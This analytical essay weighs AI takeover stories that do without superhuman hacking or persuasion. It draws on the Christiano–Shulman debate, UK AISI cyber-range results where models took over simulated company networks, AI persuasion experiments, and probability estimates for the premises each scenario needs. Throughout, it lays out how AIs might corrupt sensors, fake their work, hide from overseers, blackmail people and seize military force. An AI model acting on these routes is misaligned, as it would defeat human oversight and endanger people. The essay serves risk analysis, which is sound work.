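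On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

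Anthropic's delay contradicts Hobbhahn's assumption that no leading company would pause voluntarily, and shows that a company can slow down before an accident forces it to. But a blogger who works with AI coding agents every day asks in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* how anyone outside Anthropic could know the pause had happened. Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when its security is good enough.

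Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The company still released new models in September and November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors apparently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a costly one.

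The proposed delays also differ greatly in length. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example encourages others to join the race toward superintelligence, and that its own standards are still inadequate.

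Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. He doesn't think voluntary choices are enough because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants regulators to have the power to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

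The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September falls far short of this. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a way for companies to "self-police". Hobbhahn was therefore closer to right in expecting governments to rely on developers' good intentions than in expecting developers never to pause.

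Jedlička's prediction that people would react before the most advanced AI arrived has also held up, but the people who slowed training in 2026 were mostly company executives, who can reverse those decisions as easily as they made them. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift. A binding law would be much stronger evidence against the slow stories than another voluntary pause, because it would also apply to companies that did not want to pause.

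## Where hacking, persuasion and force come back into the stories

A company or government can pause AI only while people still control the machines, so every failure story must include a point at which people lose that control. Some stories that begin without superhuman hacking or persuasion reintroduce one of them at that point, occasionally under another name. The replacement test, which puts competent human professionals in the AI's place, works on a single step as well as on a whole story.

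### The last steps of four stories

The table applies both versions of the test to the late steps.

| Story | What returns late | One competent team per task | As many professionals as AIs, at AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | Manipulation that human reasoning can't match | Not enough | Possibly enough |
| Christiano's 2021 factory story | Machines corrupt the sensors everywhere | Enough at one site | Enough if they had built the sensors |
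| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Break-ins and recruitment, then worldwide infiltration | Enough for the early steps | Possibly enough for the rest |
| Kulveit and colleagues, extreme version | Manipulation that reliably overrides human judgment | Not enough | Doubtful |

Part I of *What failure looks like* ends with people unable to compete with "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception". People already take most of the steps that lead there, since advertisers manipulate customers and lobbyists capture regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether Part I was about a future catastrophe or about current events. But professional persuaders have never defeated everyone's reasoning at once. They work against one another, and audiences learn their tricks. If the advertising industry were as large and fast as the AI population, audiences might have too little time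 to learn them.

Even then, human reasoning would have to stay roughly as good as it is now. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to solve the problems of Part I by default, because they could use AI to reason better. Another commenter, Wei Dai, imagined AI-powered "memetic warfare" that leaves all humans effectively insane. He considered this an extreme case of Part I, but Christiano considered it a different problem. If Part I stops well short of Dai's version, the AI can be much less persuasive.

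In Christiano's 2021 story, the machines built the sensors they later corrupt, so they don't have to break in from outside. A dishonest contractor could likewise tamper with cameras he had installed in a building. Christiano had already written, in a passage quoted in the same comments, that even an AI of human-level ability could work with an outside attacker to corrupt a sensor. The difficult part is corrupting sensors at thousands of sites, with a hundred backups for each camera, before anyone notices a failed attempt. Because the machines have access, they don't need exceptional skill, but they still have to act together.

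Karnofsky's AIs exploit ordinary security holes and recruit allies through deception, blackmail and sincere promises of better treatment once AIs are in charge. They may also fake their work, so that a company sees a profitable server farm while the AIs use it as a headquarters. Spies, blackmailers and embezzlers do similar things on a smaller scale.

Two of Karnofsky's later possibilities go much further. AIs could gain control of substantial military resources by threatening leaders, or infiltrate computers worldwide until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. No human team has done either. Karnofsky thinks the infiltration might be possible if the AIs greatly outnumbered human security staff and coordinated with the AIs meant to help those staff. He also suggests that AIs might not need either step, because they might already be operating drones and other weapons.

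In his scenario where people cautiously run only a few AIs, a single AI would have to hack into enough servers to copy itself before it could earn money and recruit allies. A takeover depends more on hacking when people have given less to AI systems.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people choose AI companions for their limitless patience and AI-made entertainment for its low cost. Only the extreme version includes manipulation that reliably overrides human judgment. Cults and propaganda ministries win over many people, but not reliably, so even a huge number of human professionals probably could not achieve this. The story does not need this step, because AI systems could still outbid people for land and energy even if everyone's judgment remained intact.

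Their account of the state relies on a less obvious enabler, automated security forces that predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government. Secret police have infiltrated opposition movements for centuries, but revolutions have still surprised them. A government with the equivalent of one officer for every citizen might do better. It would need a great deal of data and many AIs, but since the government would buy the automated forces itself, no AI would have to seize them.

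### Shulman and Christiano on armed force

Armed force is easy to overlook because several of these stories barely mention it. In a 2019 comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers into imagining a catastrophe without robot armies. In his view, the AI systems in the story end up controlling or creating the military power that matters, then take what humans own, and people can't fight back even if they unite.

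His example was an article by Dylan Matthews for the news site Vox. Matthews wrote that Part I envisions "human irrelevance", not exactly extinction. He described a later breakdown of society in which machines that are great at persuading people go on giving advice, and some people follow it. He had taken Christiano's word "influence" to mean social influence, the kind a startup founder needs with investors or someone who wants a new law needs with members of Congress. Matthews concluded that machine learning would probably produce programs extremely good at influencing people.

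Shulman replied that the influence-seeking in Part II comes from selection. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so, like living things, they will spread if developers produce them and don't weed them out. They come into conflict with humans when they can gain from it, and that conflict can look like robot armies taking control. Matthews had therefore added superhuman persuasion to a story that does not need it.

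Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake and said he should change the word. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, but preferred it to "power", which tends to start arguments about what power is. He thought the article described Part I better than Part II, which he said really is more like *Terminator*. He also said the danger is a conflict with systems much more capable than people, whereas Matthews had presented it as AI becoming worse at its intended task.

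Christiano was less willing to put robot armies at the center of the story. He expected people to lose before an army of machines could defeat a united humanity, because AIs would have easier ways to win than a straightforward war. He worried that describing such a war might make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only give people more time. Shulman accepted that AIs could act earlier against a divided humanity and use other tools. But he argued that they would still end up controlling the means of coercion, and that readers should know this. He suggested that Christiano's focus on how people lose control had made that outcome less clear.

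Christiano conceded that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still thought it was accurate to say that military leaders might give an order and find that their forces ignored it.

Christiano more firmly defended leaving armies out of Part I. He argued that developers could probably train AI systems not to kill people, for instance by having them choose actions that should lead to videos people find acceptable. When society first goes off course, those videos would still look fine, and nobody could see the problem without understanding facts too complicated for humans. He worried that people who picture killer robots will look for an objective that forbids killing and become too optimistic about solutions that don't address the deeper problem.

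He also thought that people could still change the outcome during the earlier loss of control, but that it would be far too late once armies were killing everyone. He meant Part I to be reasonably accurate whatever readers believed about a later explosion in AI ability. But he admitted that it was misleading about time, since the period it describes could be brief. He wrote that if machines had built a structure around the Sun by 2050, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

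Shulman then asked about the videos. Christiano had written elsewhere that an AI could get perfect videos by tampering with the camera, and Shulman asked whether he was now confident that no company would build such a system. Christiano answered that his story requires people to have *some* AI that behaves well, but doesn't require every company to build one. He added that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through suspicious intermediate stages, which a weaker AI could recognize and penalize. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after things went wrong.

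Part of the disagreement came from their overall expectations. Christiano thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe, so he expected a typical failure to be a narrow one, after they had already prevented the most obvious disasters. Shulman doubted that such partial success would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align other systems and undo earlier damage, while people who had lost that ability would lose nearly everything. He could also imagine a mixed outcome in which AI systems and their armies take over the United States and China, but Japan's AI systems remain under human control.

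Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked why armies were needed at all. She could imagine a takeover mostly by persuasion, in which AIs eliminate people only after taking control. People might even agree to euthanasia without understanding what it meant. Her version can do without armies only because the persuasion is far more powerful.

Shulman is right that the end of a takeover story usually requires force. People who realize what they have lost will try to take it back unless something stops them. Force is unnecessary only if they never want to resist, either because AI has persuaded them or because they are comfortable. But force doesn't require superhuman hacking. If armies already run on AI, the machines can disobey without breaking into anything, just as soldiers can mutiny. Dai cited China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves, as a case that didn't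 need especially strong coordination.

The researcher Richard Ngo later criticized Part II for leaving this vague. He asked whether a collapse would be irreversible only if AI controlled armies, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well the AIs would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time. He became less confident in the scenario because the essay didn't cover these questions.

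### Measured hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, *The Last Ones*, simulates a company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

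A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed *Cooling Tower*, a range focused on the systems that control industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results AISI published on December 1 from a harder range, *Zero Energy*.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
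|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

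The earlier ranges were easy in important ways. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The result showed that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it was inside.

AISI designed Zero Energy to be more secure. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models started with a network connection but no login details for the company's domains. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator account.

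AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. They formed hypotheses about the company's services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and a model solved it "the first time we used it". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

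The test still left out much of what protects real companies. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because that protection did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error in the range's router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers outside them. The network also lacked the cloud services and real users that most companies have.

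Other limits mean the test may have understated what the models can do. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved their results, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He also said the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

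We can't tell from Zero Energy whether these models are better hackers than the best human teams, because the published accounts give no human result for comparison. The accounts do show that AI can do difficult professional work at a very low price. Karnofsky's assumption that AIs could find holes in company servers is therefore now easy to imagine. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents broke into a real company, though the company noticed.

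This ability is also spreading. In 2026 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closer to the leading models on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It did not predict whether open-weight models would match the leading models' more recent jumps. Defenders can use such models too, and AISI says some defenders have reported significant advances in finding weaknesses.

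### Measured persuasion

Persuasion is harder to score than hacking, because researchers have to measure whether people changed their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with political statements before and after talking with an AI. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Across conditions, the AI moved people by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would raise this to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

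They found little support for the idea that an AI can find the perfect argument for each person. Personalizing the conversation never added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but the most persuasive methods tended to make the claims less accurate. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent when researchers told it to rely on information.

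One of their methods closely resembles Christiano's example of winning Bob's vote. To reward persuasion, they trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person received the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

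The effect was small, but it is direct evidence for the mechanism in Part I. It also required no intention to deceive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate without becoming significantly more persuasive. The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. These included professional fundraisers, the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The people whom the humans and AI tried to persuade did not know which they were talking to.

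| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

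The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. Its usual performance looks like expert persuasion delivered very fast. A human team would fail the strict replacement test here, but the same team working at the AI's pace might pass the loose one.

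In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to them raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, which matters for people who talk to an AI every day.

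The experimental conditions also favored the AI. Paid volunteers spent a median of 14 minutes in a text conversation about politics with a stranger. People who would never agree to such a conversation might respond differently, and a trusted friend might be harder for an AI to beat. The researchers did not test experienced negotiators or politicians, and they disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders.

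### Any target or one particular target

Hackenburg and colleagues' results make mass persuasion more believable, but they don't show that AI could take control of a government by talking to its leaders. Giving 21 pence to charity is respectable and risks little, while a minister who hands an AI control of the army risks prison. The minister also has colleagues who can object, and may have an AI adviser arguing the other way. The decision would take longer than 14 minutes, so the effect would have time to fade.

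The results matter more in stories where the AI can make use of anyone it persuades. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Agreeing with a policy is far easier than secretly renting servers for an AI, but Karnofsky's AIs need only a few people to do something like that.

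Hacking, too, is much easier when an AI needs any one of several targets than when it needs all of them. Suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of taking over a network, as the newer Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, and its attempts on different networks are independent. Its chance of success is 99.99 percent if it needs any one of ten networks, but about 0.6 percent if it needs all ten. An AI looking for somewhere to run copies of itself needs only one. Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable is closer to needing all ten, because one traced break-in could expose its whole plan.

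A skeptic who rejected Sable because they thought no AI could break into a well-protected company now needs a more specific objection. The strongest remaining one is that Sable has to avoid detection for years while people are looking for intruders. AISI's published range results don't test this, because nobody was defending the networks. AISI plans to add active defenses, and a model that succeeded against them without being noticed would weaken this objection too.

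## What the stories must assume instead

An AI that already runs a country's factories needs much less skill to seize them than Sable does as a stolen file. But the author has to explain why people put the AI in charge and why they left it in charge after things began to go wrong. These explanations are replacement assumptions, the premises a story must add once it drops an enabler.

### Seven scenarios compared

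The researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known takeover scenarios to find out what each assumes, in two posts introduced by *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?* (2021). They looked at which crucial decisions companies or governments must get wrong, such as releasing a dangerous system, and what the AI systems must be able to do to gain control. They also rated the competitive pressure in each scenario and how easily problems with the AI systems could be patched.

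Five of the seven scenarios are Christiano's three stories and Critch's slow and fast ones. In the sixth, "brain in a box", a single AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over. In the seventh, "soft takeoff", progress is slower, but one research project gets so far ahead that its AI can defeat both humanity and rival AIs.

| Scenario | Crucial decisions | Competitive pressure | Takeover capability | Patchability |
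|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Building the AI, perhaps releasing it | Matters little after release | Extreme, since the AI starts with almost nothing | Irrelevant, since nobody has time for repairs |
| Soft takeoff | Concentrating research in one project | A race for military or economic dominance | Very high, since rivals have advanced AI too | Too low to fix the AI in time |
| Critch's fast story | Sharing or leaking the breakthrough | Strong | Enough to win after building infrastructure | Perhaps high, but people leave the AIs alone |
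| Christiano's Part I | Automating widely, responding weakly to warning signs | Quite strong | Almost none | Intermediate |
| Christiano's factory story | Automating widely, answering small disasters with patches | Somewhat strong | Enough to seize the sensors, with factories and drones already in hand | Lower than in Part I |
| Critch's production web | Automating widely, responding poorly to small disasters | Very strong | Somewhat less than in the factory story | Similar to the factory story |
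| Christiano's Part II | Automating widely despite worsening disasters | Strong | Lower than in the factory story, since the AIs act at a moment of weakness | Low |

Clarke and Martin found that, roughly, the less pressure people are under and the better their decisions, the more capable the AI has to be for disaster to follow. So a story with a weaker AI has to assume stronger pressure or worse decisions. This follows from the fact that the AIs in a takeover story have to overcome whatever resistance people put up, and is not a result from data.

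The trade-off also explains why authors who leave out hacking and persuasion tend to write stories that unfold slowly. An AI that provokes opposition on its first day has to get hold of other people's machines and money, and hacking and persuasion are the obvious ways to do that. AIs that have spent years running the economy might need only robots, drones or biotechnology to keep what they already control.

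The ratings in the table are best guesses, and one changed between the two posts. Clarke and Martin first thought the factory story needed somewhat more competitive pressure than Part I (or faster progress), because people see more accidents and carry on anyway. They later thought it needed less pressure, because people put so much effort into repairs. Both judgments make sense if "pressure" covers both the pressure to keep using a system and the pressure to skimp on fixing it, since a company could face a great deal of the first and very little of the second.

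Martin also changed the settings to create new scenarios, which show how the trade-off works. In "Compounding Disasters", pressure is very high, decisions are very bad and patches hardly work. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. After enough of these disasters, even AIs less competent than those in Part II can take over.

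In "Automated War", the AIs faithfully serve the countries that built them, but they misjudge one another and their own chances of winning. They start arms races and then wars, and their operators can't make them stand down. The story must assume military competition and governments that hand command to machines whose flaw doesn't show up in testing, but it hardly needs AIs with harmful goals of their own.

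A third variation lowers the AI's general ability but gives it one exceptional skill, such as manipulation or cyberattack. This won't convince a reader who doubts that an AI could have that skill, because the story still depends on it.

Clarke and Martin also suggest counting the decisions a scenario depends on. A scenario is less plausible if many separate decisions all have to go wrong than if it would happen whichever way most of them went. Part I does well by this test, since it requires hardly any specific mistakes, only that people make no concerted effort to stop automation.

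### The added premises

The next table applies the same idea to stories that try to avoid superhuman hacking or persuasion. If a story brings back an extreme version of either, the table uses the milder version.

| Story | What it drops | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's Part I | Hacking, and persuasion until late | People delegate to systems that pursue proxies, and lose the ability to judge the results before they find a better method |
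| Christiano's factory story | Breaking in from outside | Machines build the sensors that people rely on, repairs hide the problem, and the machines act together at thousands of sites |
| Critch's production web | Both | Firms that ignore their owners outgrow firms that serve them, governments fall behind, and machines guard the facilities |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Both | Institutions stop needing people, fail to correct one another, and citizens don't act while they still have leverage |
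| Christiano's Part II | Both | Training often produces systems that seek influence and hide it, and society comes to depend on them too much to recover |
| Karnofsky's story | Superhuman skill at any single task | Hundreds of millions of copies exist, take the same side and get a base that governments leave alone |
| Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" | Any hostile AI | Separate harms make one another worse, and the collapse is permanent |
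| Kendiukhov's scenarios | A brilliant AI | People keep making elementary mistakes, and the damage doesn't halt AI development first |

Most entries in the last column concern people and institutions. A security engineer is well placed to judge whether an AI could break into any computer, but has no special insight into whether voters would act in time. Economists and historians know more about that. Skeptics who reject Sable for good technical reasons therefore need different reasons to reject the production web.

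The added premises also have to hold for longer. A superhuman hacker might need only a few weeks of success, while the slow stories need people in many countries to keep delegating for years without a lasting change of mind. After the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, leading developers paused some of their work, but only briefly.

### An example with invented numbers

Four premises recur in different forms across the table: people delegate widely to AI, they don't stop when warned, fixes work at first but fail late, and by then nobody can reverse the loss of control. A reader can compare this set with a superhuman ability such as hacking or persuasion by estimating the probability of each. Both kinds of story also share premises, such as AI systems ending up with goals that nobody intended. The example holds those fixed, so only the superhuman ability and the premises that replace it differ.

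Suppose two readers both give a superhuman enabler a 10 percent chance but disagree about the premises that replace it. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises in the rows above it, so the second row gives the chance that people don't halt, given that they have already delegated widely.

| Premise | First reader | Product so far | Second reader | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
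| Wide delegation | 0.8 | 80% | 0.9 | 90% |
| No halt after warnings | 0.5 | 40% | 0.8 | 72% |
| Fixes that fail late | 0.5 | 20% | 0.8 | 58% |
| Irreversibility | 0.5 | 10% | 0.8 | 46% |

The first reader should find the new story no more likely than the old one. To this reader, each replacement assumption looks at least as likely as not, but together they are exactly as improbable as the superhuman hacker. The second reader should find the new story more than four times as likely as the old one. The two readers agree about AI's abilities, but the second expects people to handle AI much worse.

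With four replacements, someone who gives the enabler a 10 percent chance breaks even when the replacements' probabilities average about 0.56, since 0.56 to the fourth power is about 0.1. Someone who gives the enabler only a 1 percent chance breaks even at about 0.32. So people gain the most from the switch if they firmly reject superhuman hacking and persuasion but are only moderately optimistic about institutions.

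The probability entered for each premise should be conditional on the earlier premises. Martin's argument about patchability implies that the second and third premises tend to hold together, because people are less likely to halt when their repairs seem to be working. Suppose that, given wide delegation, fixes have a 50 percent chance of failing late, and that people carry on with probability 0.8 if fixes fail late and 0.2 otherwise. The overall chance of no halt is then 0.5, but fixes fail late in 80 percent of the cases in which people carry on, so the third entry should be 0.8. A reader who judges each premise separately could easily enter 0.5 instead, and correcting that entry would raise a total of 10 percent to 16 percent.

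The two totals may also describe different disasters, and a less demanding story may be more probable partly because it ends less badly. Clarke and Martin guess that the AI systems in Part I would have perhaps an even chance of leaving some humans alive, though mostly without power. If that applied here, extinction would account for only about 23 points of the second reader's 46 percent. A commenter on *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* thought that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without superintelligence.

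### More than one way to fail

Each story is conjunctive, meaning that all its premises must hold, so it can't be likelier than its least likely premise. But a reader doesn't have to choose between the two stories. Together they are disjunctive, since either one is enough for disaster, and the chance that at least one happens is at least as high as the chance of the likelier one.

The first reader gives a 10 percent chance to the route through a superhuman enabler and 10 percent to the route through the replacements. If the two are independent, the chance that neither works is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, which leaves a 19 percent chance that at least one does. If they could never both happen, the chance of at least one would be 20 percent. It would stay at 10 percent only if both routes worked in exactly the same circumstances.

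The shared premises still limit the total. If this reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems end up with goals nobody intended, and both routes need that, the 19 percent falls to 9.5 percent. Adding a hundred more routes that need it couldn't raise the total above 50 percent. Ten stories that all rely on alignment being hard are therefore not ten separate pieces of evidence.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans. In one, AI systems make up a growing share of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to turn control over to them. Sotala points out that this doesn't exclude the other three, because an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

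*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a later book chapter by Sotala, breaks the usual takeover story into parts that can vary separately: how large an advantage the AI gets, when it turns against people, where its abilities come from, how it becomes free to act, and how many AIs there are. Most of these parts have options that don't require a break-in. For example, an AI's creators might free it for profit, for criminal purposes, on ethical grounds, because they trust it, or because they are dying and have nothing to lose. An AI that only advised a company could even be in charge while officially confined, if nobody dared risk their job by ignoring its advice.

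He also questions the assumption that an AI would wait until it was sure to win. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of taking over now but a 2 percent chance next year, because a rival may move first. If its only goal is takeover, it should try now. In his scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems make such attempts and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He counts a disaster as catastrophic if it kills ten million people or more, so these attempts can be catastrophic even if they all fail.

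Some of these options still involve social manipulation and cyberwarfare, which Sotala lists among the abilities that could make an otherwise unimpressive AI dangerous. He is therefore arguing against treating any single combination as *the* story, not for dropping hacking and persuasion. A survey that Clarke and Martin cite also supports this view. It was aimed at leading researchers on AI safety and governance, and its participants estimated that brain in a box and the two parts of *What failure looks like* together covered about half of existential catastrophes from AI, with other scenarios making up the rest.

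A story that leaves out an enabler also doesn't deny that AI could have it. If Karnofsky's AIs enter a company through a security hole that any competent hacker could find, the story works whether or not they could have found one that was harder to find. So the first reader's 10 percent for the replacement route covers worlds with and without superhuman hackers. Adding the premise that no such hacker ever exists would lower the figure, to 9 percent if that premise had a 90 percent chance and was independent of the rest. Kendiukhov makes a similar point about his own scenarios. He thinks the threat from far more intelligent systems is also real, and expects it to kill us if we survive the clumsier ones.

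The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), writing in *AI & Society*, describes a threat model related to Kasirzadeh's. He also regards the two accounts as complementary, because they frame the danger differently and draw on different evidence, and so together make a more robust case for taking the whole family of accounts seriously. He is right to the extent that the evidence differs, but having two accounts doesn't support a premise they share, such as the claim that society could not recover.

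### The case for keeping superhuman abilities

Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that a milder story is possible. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on their book's website, they sketch one in which AI never makes a sudden leap but spreads slowly through the economy. It often pursues ends that nobody quite intended, and people get by with makeshift fixes. Then, on an otherwise ordinary day, the world passes the point at which AIs acting together could cut humanity out. This story resembles Christiano's and Karnofsky's.

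They chose Sable partly because a story set near the present is easier to write. They also made its human opponents fairly competent. According to the book's website, Galvanic is fairly careful in the story "to provide a challenge to Sable". Clarke and Martin's trade-off applies here too, because an author who gives the defenders more sense has to give the AI more ability.

Their main reason for keeping superhuman abilities is that they expect AI to have them. In their view, a story without these abilities has to end early or assume that progress stops at a convenient level. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* treats even Sable's slow expansion as a concession to the reader, and notes that in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, experts were still saying that AI wouldn't master language any time soon. Recent results give this view some support. In the newsletter *Import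 AI 462*, Clark (2026) calls the results of Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert persuaders definitive.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path. *Resources for Part II* concedes that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path unlikely, but they argue that nearly all the paths lead to the same outcome. They say their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of their book, and the story only illustrates those arguments.

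A weaker AI in the story may also lead readers to propose defenses that would fail against a stronger one. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* discusses two such defenses. Governments could make laboratories check orders for dangerous DNA, but some laboratory might accept a high enough price to skip the check, and a list of known viruses wouldn't catch a new one. Companies could use AI to secure their networks, but weak AI would fix only superficial flaws, and an AI that could secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous itself. Even if both defenses worked, a superintelligence could start a religion, buy robots to build its own laboratory, or do something nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the realistic time to stop a superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

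Yudkowsky has made a related objection to replacing advanced nanotechnology with engineered pandemics. An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon lose electricity, so it first needs a way to keep its computers running. A pandemic could replace nanotechnology as a means of killing people, but not as a means of manufacturing. He also feared that people would start thinking up film plots in which humanity beats the virus. Others in the discussion suggested a small human workforce that depends on the AI for medicine, or ordinary robots under only moderately more intelligent control, though Yudkowsky doubted that such robots could rebuild an economy. Either way, the story needs an added premise to fill the gap, as with hacking and persuasion.

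One reply from critics is that the defenses can be useful even if they can't stop a superintelligence. Weaker systems will probably come first, and better network security could stop many of the AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario from exploiting ordinary security holes. When a reader asked Sotala whether he meant his scenarios to persuade people or to point to safeguards that would work against a "dumb" AI, he said both. He added that such safeguards depend heavily on the scenario. For instance, regulating companies that let AI run their daily business helps only if that is how AI gains power.

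Another critic thought Yudkowsky was wrong to imagine advanced AI attacking a world that hadn't adapted to it. The critic argued that by the time AI could build such powerful technology, earlier inventions would already have changed people's defenses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar case against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned superintelligent AI kills most or all humans. He considered biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and argued that none of them made the AI's victory certain.

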